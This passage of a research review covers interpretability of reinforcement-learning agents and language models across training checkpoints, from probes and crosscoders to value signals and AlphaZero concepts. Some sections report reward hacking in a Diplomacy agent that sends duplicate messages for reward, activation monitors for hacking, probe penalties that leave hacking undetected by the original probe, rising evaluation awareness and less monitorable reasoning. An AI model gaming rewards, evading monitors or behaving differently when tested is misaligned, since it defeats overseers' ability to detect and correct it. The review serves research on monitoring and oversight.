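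Prediction from behaviour also has theoretical limits. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) describes a medical AI that has learned the exact effects of two treatments. If its patients also start taking a drug that fixes their blood pressure, two internal models that both fit everything observed so far can lead it to choose different treatments. If the AI pursues some proxy for the patients' health, and nobody knows how the two are related, its past behaviour gives no information about which treatment it will choose in the new situation. Brown and Young can also use the choices of similar agents, but these help only if the new agent really is similar.

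In at least one language model, scores fitted to the model's choices correspond to a direction in its activations that affects those choices. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) fitted scores to two models' choices between tasks, then trained linear probes to predict the scores from activations. On new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted scores at 0.87 in Gemma-3-27B and 0.94 in Qwen-3.5-122B. When the researchers added the probe's direction to one task's activations in Gemma and subtracted it from the other's, the model chose the first task about 99% of the time, compared with about 1% when they reversed the signs. The same method had no comparable effect in Qwen, even though the probe was more accurate there.

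Gilg and colleagues trained their probes on scores from the same model's choices. A prediction from training history would be a more independent check, because it uses no data from the agent under study. *The Value Axis* (2026) describes a simple check of this kind in language models. After the researchers trained 50 models to prefer particular words, an internal measure of value rose for those words, even in ordinary sentences. This measure also varies with a model's confidence that it is on the right track, so it may be closer to a value function than to the model's values.

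The maze agents would allow a more detailed comparison. Latent policy gradients predict that an agent trained on a red diamond and then a red cross depends less on the cross shape than an agent trained only on the red cross. A researcher could find the direction that encodes "cross" in each network, remove it, and see how often each agent still reaches a red cross. If removing it affected both agents equally, even though their choices differed as predicted, that direction would probably not be the cause of their different preferences.

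## Language-model agents trained with reinforcement learning

The game agents in the earlier sections started with random weights, so any concept researchers could read from their activations had formed during reinforcement learning. A language model has already learned to predict text from a huge collection of writing before reinforcement learning begins. It can do some arithmetic, write code and describe people's intentions, and its activations encode many of the concepts involved. Finding a concept in the trained model is therefore little evidence of what reinforcement learning changed. Researchers have to compare the model with the version from before reinforcement learning to find out whether training added the concept, strengthened it, or changed how the model uses it.

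For a language model, an action is the choice of the next token (a word or part of a word), and the policy gives each token a probability based on the text so far. The reward often comes only at the end, for example 1 if the answer to a maths problem is correct and 0 if it isn't. One common algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the model write K answers to the same problem and compares each answer's reward with the group's average:

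A_i = R_i − (R_1 + … + R_K)/K

Training makes an answer more likely if A_i is positive and less likely if A_i is negative. If all K answers are wrong, every A_i is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. With K = 16, a model that solves a problem 10% of the time produces at least one correct answer in 81% of groups, while one that solves it 0.1% of the time does so in only 1.6%. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) links this to the classical problem of exploration. Training succeeds or fails depending on whether the base model (the model before reinforcement learning) already gives the desired behaviour enough probability.

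### Better reasoning or better formatting?

For *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, Du, Tang and colleagues (2026) tracked a small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 13 checkpoints while GRPO trained it on maths. Sparse autoencoders trained separately on each checkpoint would number their features in arbitrary order, so feature 500 in one would have no connection to feature 500 in the next. The researchers therefore pooled the activations from the base model and all the checkpoints, trained one autoencoder per layer on the pool, and used it for every checkpoint. They could then measure how far each feature f drifted:

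Δ_f = average activation at the last checkpoint − average activation in the base model

Only about ten features changed substantially. The largest drift was 0.060 in layer 27, close to the output, compared with 0.013 in layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, the edges of formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of new reasoning steps. The features that weakened responded to the objects and units in the problem and to connecting text.

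Training also taught the model to put its answer in a fixed wrapper. The researchers scored answers both strictly, requiring the wrapper, and leniently, ignoring it. A short training run raised strict accuracy a lot and lenient accuracy much less. They then added the directions of the strengthened features to the base model's activations at layer 27, without any training.

| Model | Correct and in the wrapper | Used the wrapper |
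|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 9.2% |
| Base model with the features added | 19.2% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 53.3% |

Random directions did not have the same effect. On these figures, the added features reproduce the whole gain in strict accuracy, although the share given in the paper's abstract is around 80%. Lenient accuracy changed only modestly, so the features mainly reproduce the format.

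Another 2,000 steps of training raised lenient accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%. Strict accuracy was also 40.8%, so by then practically every correct answer was in the wrapper. The model learned the format first, and about 86% of the total strengthening of features happened within the first 50 steps.

The researchers also asked whether the base model could already solve the problems that training seemed to fix. They found 29 school maths problems that a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, got wrong before training when it always chose the most likely token, but solved after training. When they instead sampled the base model's answers at random, a single attempt was correct 23.5% of the time. Eight attempts included a correct answer for 78% of the problems, and 64 attempts did so for all 29. This is roughly what one would expect from an algorithm that can only reinforce answers the model sometimes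 gives. However, the problems were few and fairly easy, and an answer can be correct even when the reasoning is wrong.

Removing a small set of arithmetic features substantially reduced accuracy, while removing formatting features or random ones made almost no difference. This result doesn't fit a purely cosmetic account. But adding the arithmetic features to the base model recovered only a small part of the gain. Du and colleagues infer that reasoning depends on a computation sustained over many steps, which a fixed vector can't supply. Their autoencoder may also have missed features that occur only in the middle of a solution, because its training activations came from the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

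Other research is also divided on whether reinforcement learning gives a model new abilities. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which the base model catches up with the trained one if it gets enough attempts, and others in which the trained model finds solutions that the base model never produces. Both findings could be right if reinforcement learning extends a model's abilities only when earlier training has supplied the basic skills to combine. Several studies of model internals suggest that reinforcement learning mostly affects when a model uses abilities it already has. For example, base models already have directions that control backtracking, which is when a model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. Even when individual features change only slightly, there can be wider changes in how information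 moves through the network. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) compared several pairs of models and found that reinforcement learning strengthened the signals between components and made their patterns more varied.

### The same data, two kinds of training

A change during reinforcement learning might come from the maths problems rather than the method. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, therefore trained two copies of each base model on the same maths data, one by reinforcement learning and the other by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates a teacher's written solutions. The table gives percentage scores on a maths test and two tests of other knowledge.

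| Base model | Training | MATH500 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ (science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | None | 26.0 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| | Supervised | 68.4 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| | Reinforcement | 77.0 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 40.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| | Supervised | 69.2 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| | Reinforcement | 71.4 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

To compare the insides of two models, the researchers used a crosscoder. This is a sparse autoencoder that encodes both models' activations as one shared list of features and then rebuilds each model's activations separately. Feature k contributes a vector b_k to the base model's activations and a vector t_k to the trained model's. The score

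r_k = ‖t_k‖ / (‖b_k‖ + ‖t_k‖)

is 0.5 for a feature that contributes equally to both models, and near 1 for one that belongs almost entirely to the trained model. Most features scored close to 0.5 after either kind of training. Supervised fine-tuning produced many features above 0.8, and also left many that only the base model used. Reinforcement learning produced few at either extreme.

The researchers repeated this at five checkpoints, each time listing the 50 features most specific to the trained model. Much of the list stayed the same from early on with supervised fine-tuning, but with reinforcement learning, lists from consecutive checkpoints shared almost no features until near the end. Shi and colleagues take this to mean that reinforcement learning keeps reorganising the features. But few features were clearly specific to the reinforcement-learning model, so the top 50 may have been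 almost tied, and small errors could have changed which features were listed. Each checkpoint also had its own crosscoder, which makes features harder to match than with the shared autoencoder that Du and colleagues used.

The researchers then looked for features that help the model beyond maths. For each of five other tests, they took the questions that the base model got wrong and the trained model got right, and kept the features whose activation differed most between the two models. Fifty features qualified on all five tests in Qwen3-4B, and 16 did in Qwen2.5-7B. Setting these features to zero made the trained models fail on 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the model and test. Setting them to a high value made the base models answer 12.5% to 55.6% correctly. The effects went in the same direction on two tests not used to find the features.

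The choice of questions exaggerates both effects. The base model got all of them wrong, so any disturbance that changed its answers could only help, and the trained model got all of them right, so any disturbance could only hurt. On a question with four options, switching at random from a wrong answer to one of the other three would be correct a third of the time. Gains of 12.5% or 14.3% are therefore weak evidence that the features control generalisation, while 55.6% is harder to explain this way. Some of Qwen3-4B's improvement on CommonsenseQA could also come from learning to answer in the expected format, since its initial 20.1% is about what guessing among five options would give.

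### Tracking a Diplomacy agent through its transcripts

In Diplomacy, a board game about conquering Europe, seven players negotiate, form alliances and often betray each other. Too many behaviours could raise a player's score for anyone to list them all in advance. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied two GRPO runs in which Qwen3-235B learned to play the full game with written negotiation. Each run had 25 training steps of 128 games, making 6,400 games across both runs. Only one of the runs improved.

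In this study, the researchers fed the agent's transcripts, including its written reasoning, to a different model, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma, and extracted features from one of its middle layers with a ready-made sparse autoencoder. The features therefore describe the transcripts, not the agent's own activations. This method doesn't require access to the agent's weights, but it can't reveal anything the agent represented without writing it down.

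The procedure had five steps:

1. Cut each transcript into overlapping pieces of 1,024 tokens and record up to 100 of the most active features for each token, out of 262,000.
2. Keep only the activations on the agent's own text, and summarise each feature over the whole game, for instance by its average or maximum.
3. Find the features whose summaries rise or fall with the training step.
4. Have a language model describe each of these features and rate how interesting and coherent it is.
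5. Have a language model group similar features into "Meta-Features", each of which becomes a hypothesis about how the agent changed.

One group of four features tracked the agent's habit of talking like Napoleon. Features for "empire" and "royal titles" rose sharply at step 13. Other groups pointed to more frequent self-correction ("Wait"), proposals to divide the map into spheres of influence, and sudden switches to foreign languages. For comparison, the researchers had language models summarise the games and propose hypotheses directly.

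Three experts judged whether each hypothesis was helpful. In a separate test, three language models saw two 250-token passages, one from early in training and one from late, and guessed which came first, with and without the hypothesis. The last column shows how many hypotheses significantly improved the models' guesses.

| Source of the hypothesis | Experts' rating for helpfulness (0 to 1) | Improved the guesses |
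|---|---|---|
| Summaries by a language model | 0.90 | 21% |
| Single features | 0.63 | 45% |
| Groups of features | 0.85 | 90% |

The experts' favourites did worst in the test, partly because the summaries described long-term strategy, which rarely shows in 250 tokens. The test also helped hypotheses about visible wording, because the researchers took one passage of each pair from places where the behaviour occurred. A model that knew the hypothesis could succeed by spotting the behaviour. When the researchers drew both passages at random, the average improvement for features fell from 8% to 7%. Both averages are far below the 53% for the best group of features.

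People found the hypotheses harder to use. In a second study, volunteers gave 277 responses to 18 hypotheses, or about 15 per hypothesis. The hypothesis about spheres of influence raised their accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. The one about foreign languages lowered it by 28, partly because several of the passages contained no foreign language. Yan and colleagues conclude that a feature can seem interesting and still hinder someone trying to understand a training run.

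### Duplicate messages and a missing tool call

Reward hacking means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. In the Diplomacy runs, the agent received 1 point for each supply centre it gained and 0.02 for each message it sent during the movement phases, so 50 messages earned as much as a supply centre. One feature showed that the agent was sending duplicate messages more and more often. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found the agent had also begun to write duplicate diary entries, which earned nothing. A search for repeated text confirmed both patterns.

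The researchers describe the diary entries as reward hacking that has spread to a similar action. This resembles goal misgeneralisation, since training strengthened a broader habit than the reward required. But the researchers only observed the two behaviours increasing together. Showing that the message reward caused the duplicate diary entries would require retraining the agent without that reward.

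The features also gave early warning of the failed run. The two runs earned similar rewards until step 9, but from step 6 a classifier using 20 features could tell their transcripts apart well. Nearly all of this difference came from one feature, which responded to correct use of the tool that ends a phase of the game. Only the successful agent learned to use this tool. Counting the tool calls would presumably give the same warning, but the features were useful because nobody had thought to do that.

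The researchers also put ten of the hypotheses into an untrained agent's instructions, and its average score rose from 38.20 to 43.65. They report p = 0.006, but their test statistic fits 20 games per condition, and the paper describes ten. With ten games, the same averages and spreads would give a p-value slightly above 0.05. Since the instructions combined all ten hypotheses, the result also can't show which behaviours helped. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only one environment and a few runs, and left causal relationships largely untested.

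### Detecting reward hacking from activations

The Diplomacy method finds hacks after the agent has written them. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect reward hacking from a model's activations while it was writing. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1-8B and Falcon3-7B rather than training them by reinforcement learning. Some versions of each model saw only examples of an assistant exploiting weaknesses in how its answers are scored, some saw only ordinary instructions, and others saw a mixture containing 5%, 10%, 50% or 90% hacking examples.

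The monitor passes the activations at each token through a sparse autoencoder, compresses the result, and uses a linear classifier to estimate the probability p that the model is hacking. It then averages over T tokens and L layers:

P(hack) = (1/L) · Σ over layers [ (1/T) · Σ over tokens p ]

An answer counts as hacking if the average is at least 0.5. The researchers fitted the classifier only to the two extreme versions of each model, so it had not seen any of the mixed versions. They compared its decisions with those of GPT-4o, which read the answers. On the mixed versions, the F1 score ranged from 0.760, for Llama with 5% hacking examples, to 0.946, for Llama with 50%.

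The classifier's training labels recorded which version of the model produced the activations, not whether a particular answer was a hack, so it may have learned to recognise other effects of the fine-tuning, such as a change in style. Its agreement with GPT-4o suggests that it learned more than this, but GPT-4o can only judge the text and may miss a subtle hack.

In Llama, the signal was strongest early in the written reasoning and then declined, while in Qwen it rose towards the end. A monitor that checked only the first part of the reasoning would therefore work better for Llama than for Qwen. Asking for written reasoning strengthened the signal in Llama and Falcon when hacking examples made up only 5% or 10% of their training data, but not in the versions trained on ordinary instructions.

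A model that discovers a hack through trial and error might represent it differently from one that learned it by imitating examples. To find out, researchers would need to save checkpoints from before and after a reinforcement-learning agent discovers a hack and test the monitor on both.

### Using the monitor as a reward

A developer who can detect hacking during reinforcement learning may want to penalise it. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, add a cost for a probe's reading to the ordinary training loss:

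total loss = task loss + λ · probe cost

The penalty can change the model in two ways. Like any other penalty on the reward, it can make answers with a high probe score less likely. If the gradient also passes through the probe's score, training can directly change the activations that an answer produces, so the model could write the same hack with a lower score.

In the reinforcement-learning experiments, the penalty suppressed reward hacking and preserved honest performance on the task. When the gradient passed through the score, hacking decreased, but the original probe also became much worse at detecting it. A new linear probe fitted to the trained model could detect the hacking. When the researchers blocked that gradient, the original probe stayed largely reliable across the experiments.

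This is another reason to fit new probes at each checkpoint, as in the chess study. Fel and colleagues also found cases in which a concept disappeared from a layer or remained there in a form that no linear probe could read.

### Maps and distances in a language model

Some researchers have given language models the same kind of maze tasks as the game agents. For *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained probes on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, as it navigated grids of different sizes. The probes could partly reconstruct the map, including the positions of the agent and the goal. Separate probes for each grid size were more accurate on the smaller grids, but on grids of 11 by 11 or larger they missed the agent and the goal much more often than a single probe for all sizes did.

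The researchers also decoded the length of the shortest route to the goal. In these mazes the ideal value function depends only on this distance, so a probe for distance is nearly a probe for value. The probe's average error was about 3 steps, both before and after the model wrote out its reasoning. Always guessing the average distance on an open 15-by-15 grid with random positions would give an average error of about 4 steps. Walls and other grid sizes would change that figure, but an error of 3 steps still suggests that the model represents distance only roughly and has not worked out a route. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning makes the representation more accurate, but the similar errors before and after show little improvement for distance.

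### Does the model act on its value estimates?

Two studies of value signals in language models seem to have conflicting results. Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, studied in-context learning, in which a model learns from its prompt while its weights stay fixed. Llama 3 70B played 30 rounds of a simple game, choosing left or right twice in each round and then receiving points. The prompt included all earlier choices and rewards. After seven rounds of random choices to help it explore, the model often found the best strategy.

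The researchers looked for the temporal-difference error, the quantity that many reinforcement-learning algorithms use to correct their predictions:

δ = r + γ · max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

Q(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. If the agent expected 2 points from its last move of the game and received 5, then δ = 3. One sparse-autoencoder feature, about halfway through the network, correlated with δ at 0.58. Setting this feature to zero made Llama play worse and less like a standard learning algorithm, while removing an unrelated feature did not make its play less like that algorithm. In a second task, Llama had to predict another agent's moves on a 5-by-5 grid. Removing four similar features made its predictions much worse, while removing unrelated features hardly affected them.

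Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) report the apparently contrary result in *Represented but Not Used*. They gave Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-32B and GPT-OSS-20B two tasks, a 5-by-5 maze that the agent could see only a little at a time and a simulated web shop. The models often went back and forth between the same two places. For each state in the maze, the researchers calculated how far each move would leave the agent from the goal, given what it had seen. They then trained linear probes to predict these distances from the activations.

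In 34% to 58% of maze states, depending on the model, the probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one. The model chose the best move while the probe missed it in at most 1.8% of states. In the shop, where the probes predicted which of two products would lead to a better purchase, the probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of cases, and the reverse was true in 8% to 13%. When the researchers pushed the activations along the probe's direction, the models' choices changed little or inconsistently.

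They had more success with a different direction. They recorded how the activations changed when the values of the available actions really differed, for example when a square was blocked in one maze and free in another. They then fitted a linear map from differences in value to differences in activations:

change in activations ≈ B · change in values

Adding the changes that B predicted, mostly in later layers, moved the models towards the better action. In the maze, the smaller Qwen model's success rate rose from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's rose from 59% to 68%. In the shop, the average reward rose for all three models.

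The two studies' results are compatible because a signal can affect decisions and still be outweighed by something else, such as a tendency to repeat recent actions. Demircan and colleagues removed a signal and found that the model played worse, so the signal contributes to its choices. Luo and colleagues tested whether a correct estimate is enough to produce the correct choice, and found that often it isn't. The tasks also differ. Llama could learn from a record of its rewards which choices had earned them, whereas the maze agents had to work out the value of a move from a map.

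Demircan and colleagues trained their autoencoders without labels and only afterwards looked for a feature that matched the error, whereas Luo and colleagues trained their maze probes on correct answers from 1,200 mazes, so the probes may have done part of the calculation themselves. The agent's map was also easy to decode, and on such a small grid a weighted sum of its contents could rank four moves fairly well. The probes did beat a rule that ignored obstacles, even where the agent needed a detour. But attempts to steer the models along the probes' directions failed, so the models may have held the information needed to compute the estimate rather than the estimate itself.

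A CoinRun agent showed a similar mismatch between its value estimates and its actions. Its designers had built and trained the value function as a separate output, whereas researchers had to find a value signal in these language models before they could test whether the model used it. Neither study followed a model through reinforcement learning, so it is unknown whether such training brings the model's actions into line with its value signal, perhaps by strengthening the connection that B imitates.

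### A probe that depends on the prompt

An agent on real websites is harder to study than one in a small maze. In *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B tasks on live websites and a list of the actions available on each page. In 32.6% of its 2,071 actions, the agent tried to use something that wasn't on the list, often a search box that didn't exist.

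A linear probe could partly predict these mistakes before the agent wrote the first token of its action. Its AUC was 0.80, meaning it scored a mistaken action above a valid one 80% of the time. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of the mistakes but turned 7% of the valid actions into mistakes. At those rates, the share of invented actions would fall from about 33% to just under 10%.

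The direction lost much of its effect after a minor change in how the prompt listed the actions, so it was tied to the format as well as to the mistake. If reinforcement learning changes how a language-model agent writes its actions, as it changed the answer format in the maths experiments, a steering direction could stop working from one checkpoint to the next even though the cause of the mistake remains. The researchers also tried to find the parts of the network responsible for the mistakes, but adjusting the most promising ones corrected at most 8.9% of them.

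### Evaluation awareness and written reasoning

Some language models also reason in writing before they act, which gives developers evidence that the game agents could not provide. This reasoning can show evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, and OpenAI reported in September 2025 that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% in an experimental OpenAI training run. A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so a good result from a late checkpoint could be weaker evidence than the same result from an early one.

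When researchers measure evaluation awareness from a model's written reasoning, a rise may mean that the model suspects a test more often or that it is more likely to write its suspicion down. Training new probes at each checkpoint to detect this suspicion from the model's activations could help separate the two causes, provided that the probes don't simply respond to wording typical of tests. Researchers could then change the activations along the probe's direction to see whether the suspicion affects what the model does.

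Written reasoning may also become less informative. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become less monitorable, which makes it harder for a reader to detect unwanted behaviour. Hu and colleagues list mismatches between a model's written reasoning and its internal computation as a known failure of reasoning models. If a later checkpoint writes fewer passages about cheating or being tested, it may be behaving better, or its reasoning may reveal less. A monitor that reads activations could help distinguish these explanations, but developers would need to check it against known cases at each checkpoint, especially if they had also used it in training.

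## Why tracking becomes harder as agents grow more capable

Training can move a concept to a different direction in the network's activations between checkpoints, and a more capable agent reaches situations it didn't reach before. It may also have learned concepts that people have no word for. Larger networks and more varied environments take more work to analyze, although variety may also make a network easier to interpret.

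### When a direction changes its meaning

Suppose one layer of the mouse's network has only two activations. At checkpoint A, the first is 1 if the cheese is on the left and −1 if it is on the right. The second is 1 if there is a wall ahead and −1 if there isn't. By checkpoint B, training has rotated this representation by 90 degrees, and the later layers have adjusted so that the mouse moves exactly as before.

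At checkpoint B, a researcher applies the frozen probe from checkpoint A, w = (1, 0), and a newly fitted probe, w = (0, 1). A positive score means "left".

| Cheese | Wall ahead | Activations at A | Activations at B | Frozen probe at B | New probe at B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Yes | (1, 1) | (−1, 1) | −1 (wrong) | 1 |
| Left | No | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Right | Yes | (−1, 1) | (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 |
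| Right | No | (−1, −1) | (1, −1) | 1 (wrong) | −1 |

The frozen probe is now right half the time, which is no better than guessing. Its score is positive exactly when the way ahead is clear, so it now detects that instead. The new probe is always right. A plot of retrained probes, like those in the chess study, would stay at 100% and would not show the rotation, while a plot of the frozen probe would make it look as if the network had lost the concept.

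The rotation also affects interventions. Adding a multiple of (1, 0) at checkpoint A makes the network act as if the cheese were further to the left, but at checkpoint B the same addition changes the information about the wall instead.

A slow rotation can also look like a sudden change. After a rotation by an angle θ, the frozen probe's score is

score = c·cos θ − n·sin θ

where c is 1 or −1 for the cheese and n is 1 or −1 for the wall. The probe is right in all four positions until θ reaches 45 degrees, and in only two of them after that. A sharp drop in a frozen probe's accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network changed sharply at that point.

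It helps to report both probes' scores along with the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 0 in this example. In a real network, even two probes fitted at the same checkpoint can point in somewhat different directions, so the researcher would need to know how much they differ before attributing a low similarity between checkpoints to a rotation.

Barez and colleagues report that probes and sparse autoencoders perform worse on checkpoints other than the one they were trained on. They also describe language models in which an algorithm persists while the components that implement it change. The Heist agent's channels drifted in a similar way. The LLC of the mouse in the open grid fell while its routes stayed the same, so a network can change even when the agent's behaviour doesn't.

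### One dictionary for every checkpoint

Retrained probes at least keep the same labels, but separately trained sparse autoencoders number their features differently. Researchers can try to pair the features afterwards, but *Learning to Read Out* (2026), a study of language-model pretraining, calls this error-prone because autoencoders trained from different seeds learn partly different features. *SharedSAE* (2026) reports that only a minority of features can be paired by matching those whose activations rise and fall together.

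Another method, SAE-Track, starts each checkpoint's autoencoder from the previous checkpoint's, which keeps the features in the same order. Du and colleagues' shared autoencoder also avoids the problem, but it gives each feature a single direction for the whole run. In the two-activation example, the direction (1, 0) would stand for cheese at checkpoint A and for a clear path at checkpoint B, and the autoencoder could easily merge the two.

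A crosscoder, which Shi and colleagues used to compare two models, allows the direction to change. The same design works for a whole series of checkpoints. If a_θ(x) stands for checkpoint θ's activations on an input x, the shared features f(x) and the rebuilt activations â_θ(x) are

f(x) = σ( Σ_θ E_θ·a_θ(x) + b )

â_θ(x) = D_θ·f(x) + b_θ

E_θ and D_θ are the encoder and decoder weights for checkpoint θ, b and b_θ are constants, and σ sets most features to zero. Feature i keeps its number throughout training but has a separate decoder vector at each checkpoint. The vector's length indicates how strongly the feature is present, and a change in its angle between checkpoints shows that the feature has rotated. In the example, the cheese feature's vector would be (1, 0) at A and (0, 1) at B. Both vectors have length 1, so the crosscoder would show that the feature had rotated without weakening.

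*Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to the Pythia language models, which learn only to predict text. The team trained crosscoders on 32 snapshots of a middle layer, from step 0 to step 143,000. Around step 1,000, less than 1% of the way through training, most features turned nearly at right angles to their earlier directions. They then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled those just after step 1,000.

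Most features that formed during training were present in more than 60% of the 32 snapshots. Sixty percent is high because 11 of the snapshots come from before step 1,000, so a feature that formed at that step and lasted to the end would be present in only 66%.

A crosscoder can make a feature seem new when it isn't. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model. A standard crosscoder found 3,176 features that seemed to exist only in the chat model, but most of them were artefacts with one of two causes:

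- **Complete shrinkage:** the training penalty reduces a weak feature's decoder vector to zero in one model, although the feature is there.
- **Latent decoupling:** the base model has the concept too, but the crosscoder rebuilds it there from a different combination of features.

An example with one feature shows how shrinkage works. Suppose the feature is active at strength 1, its true contribution to a model is b, and the crosscoder is trained to find the decoder length d that minimises (b − d)² + 0.4·d. The best value is d = b − 0.2, or zero if that is negative, so a contribution of 1 becomes 0.8 and a contribution of 0.1 disappears. In a series of checkpoints, a feature that had been growing for a while would seem to start late and abruptly.

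To detect these artefacts, Minder and colleagues measured how well each supposedly new feature could explain the base model's activations. They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which keeps only the strongest features in each batch of inputs instead of penalising the lengths of the decoder vectors. This largely removed both problems. Ge and colleagues use a penalty that shrinks a feature's vector where the feature is absent, but they checked the vector lengths against linear probes. *Learning to Read Out* leaves the lengths unconstrained.

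Barez and colleagues warn that, even with BatchTopK, these methods can't yet distinguish a new feature from an old one that has rotated. They recommend treating any apparently new feature as a hypothesis. A feature's presence also doesn't show that the model uses it. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) therefore estimates how much each feature contributes to correct answers at different checkpoints of a language model, which can reveal a feature gaining or losing importance without appearing or disappearing.

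### A better agent visits different states

A crosscoder needs activations from every checkpoint on the same inputs. For Pythia, the researchers could run the same text through each checkpoint. For a reinforcement-learning agent, they would need a fixed set of positions, like those from human games in the chess study. If the positions vary between checkpoints, probe scores can change even if the network hasn't.

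Suppose a probe is right 60% of the time in dead ends and 90% of the time at open junctions, both early and late in training. The mouse spends 70% of its time in dead ends early in training and 10% late in training.

| Checkpoint | Accuracy in dead ends | Accuracy at junctions | Time in dead ends | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 60% | 90% | 70% | 69% |
| Late | 60% | 90% | 10% | 87% |

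The overall score rises by 18 points, entirely because the mouse gets stuck less often. On a fixed set of positions, half from dead ends and half from junctions, both checkpoints would score 75%.

A fixed set of states can come from a third agent, from people, or from a mixture of the checkpoints' own episodes. The researcher can also run each network on the states the other visited. If the early network scores 87% on the late agent's states, the difference in states explains the whole rise. If it still scores 69% there, and the late network also scores 69% on the early agent's states, she would have to look at how each network interacts with its usual states.

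Comparing checkpoints on a fixed set of inputs is harder when agents have memory, because their activations depend on the whole episode so far. For example, replaying a skilled Sokoban agent's observations through an early checkpoint would fill that checkpoint's memory with the results of moves it would not have made. In language models, later checkpoints may also be more likely to recognise a fixed set of tests as a test.

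Matching states avoids some of these problems. The researcher keeps only the kinds of state that both agents reach by themselves, such as junctions at the same distance from the cheese, and gives each kind the same weight m(s) at every checkpoint k:

matched score of checkpoint k = Σ_s m(s) · accuracy of checkpoint k in s

This method works less well as the agent improves because the overlap shrinks. A skilled mouse may visit so few dead ends that accuracy measured there is mostly noise, and an unskilled one may never get close to the cheese. Matching also can't fix labels that depend on what the agent does later, such as those for planned moves in Sokoban.

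These controls apply to measurement and do not explain why a network changed. McGrath and colleagues found that AlphaZero's knowledge of openings developed rapidly around the time many human concepts became readable in its network. To test whether changes in the self-play games caused this, someone would have to train some copies of a checkpoint on old games and others on new ones.

### Chess concepts that people had not named

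Fixed inputs and matched features don't help if the agent has learned a concept that nobody thinks to look for. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) searched AlphaZero for chess concepts missing from human games, then tried to teach them to grandmasters. Most of the figures below come from their revised version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025).

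The researchers used AlphaZero's training history to choose which positions to study. They took two versions of the agent 75 Elo points apart, which gives the stronger one an expected score of about 61% against the other, and kept only positions where the two preferred different moves. A concept that explains the stronger version's choice is likely to be complex and to have developed late in training.

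For each position, AlphaZero's search produces a preferred line of play and some worse ones. The researchers looked for a direction v in the network's activations along which the preferred line always scores at least as high as the worse one:

minimise ‖v‖₁ such that v · z⁺_t ≥ v · z⁻_t at every depth t

z⁺_t and z⁻_t are the activations after t moves of the preferred line and the worse line, respectively. Minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps v sparse, like the penalty on the earlier chess probes. As printed, v = 0 meets these conditions, so the calculation presumably requires a positive gap. For plans that prevent something, the inequality is reversed. The researchers ignored pairs of lines that the search rated about equally.

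They first tested the method on concepts with known labels. On new positions, the inequalities held 99% of the time for concepts such as the presence of a particular piece, but only 76% of the time for Stockfish's concepts. Strengthening a known concept's direction could also help the network solve puzzles that depended on that concept. These results support the method in general, but they don't test whether the new concepts have a causal effect on the network's play.

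To choose layers, the researchers compared the activations for 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games with those for as many positions from grandmasters' games. In layer 19, the activations spanned 8,269 independent directions for AlphaZero's positions and 7,857 for the grandmasters'. The raw inputs spanned 728 and 730, so greater variety in AlphaZero's positions probably doesn't explain the difference.

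Most of the candidate directions were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

1. **Can another network learn it?** They found positions that fit a concept and chose as a student the latest checkpoint that agreed with AlphaZero's preferred move on fewer than 20% of them. The student trained on some of the positions and took a test on the rest. This step removed 97.6% of the concepts.
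2. **Is it new to people?** They tried to rebuild each v from directions typical of AlphaZero's games, and then from directions typical of human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's directions always worked better. This removed another 27.1% of what was left.

Fewer than 2% of the candidate concepts passed both tests. Students learned more from positions that shared a concept than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. For some concepts, brief training on a few positions brought a student to a level that had taken 10,000 to 250,000 training iterations to reach through self-play.

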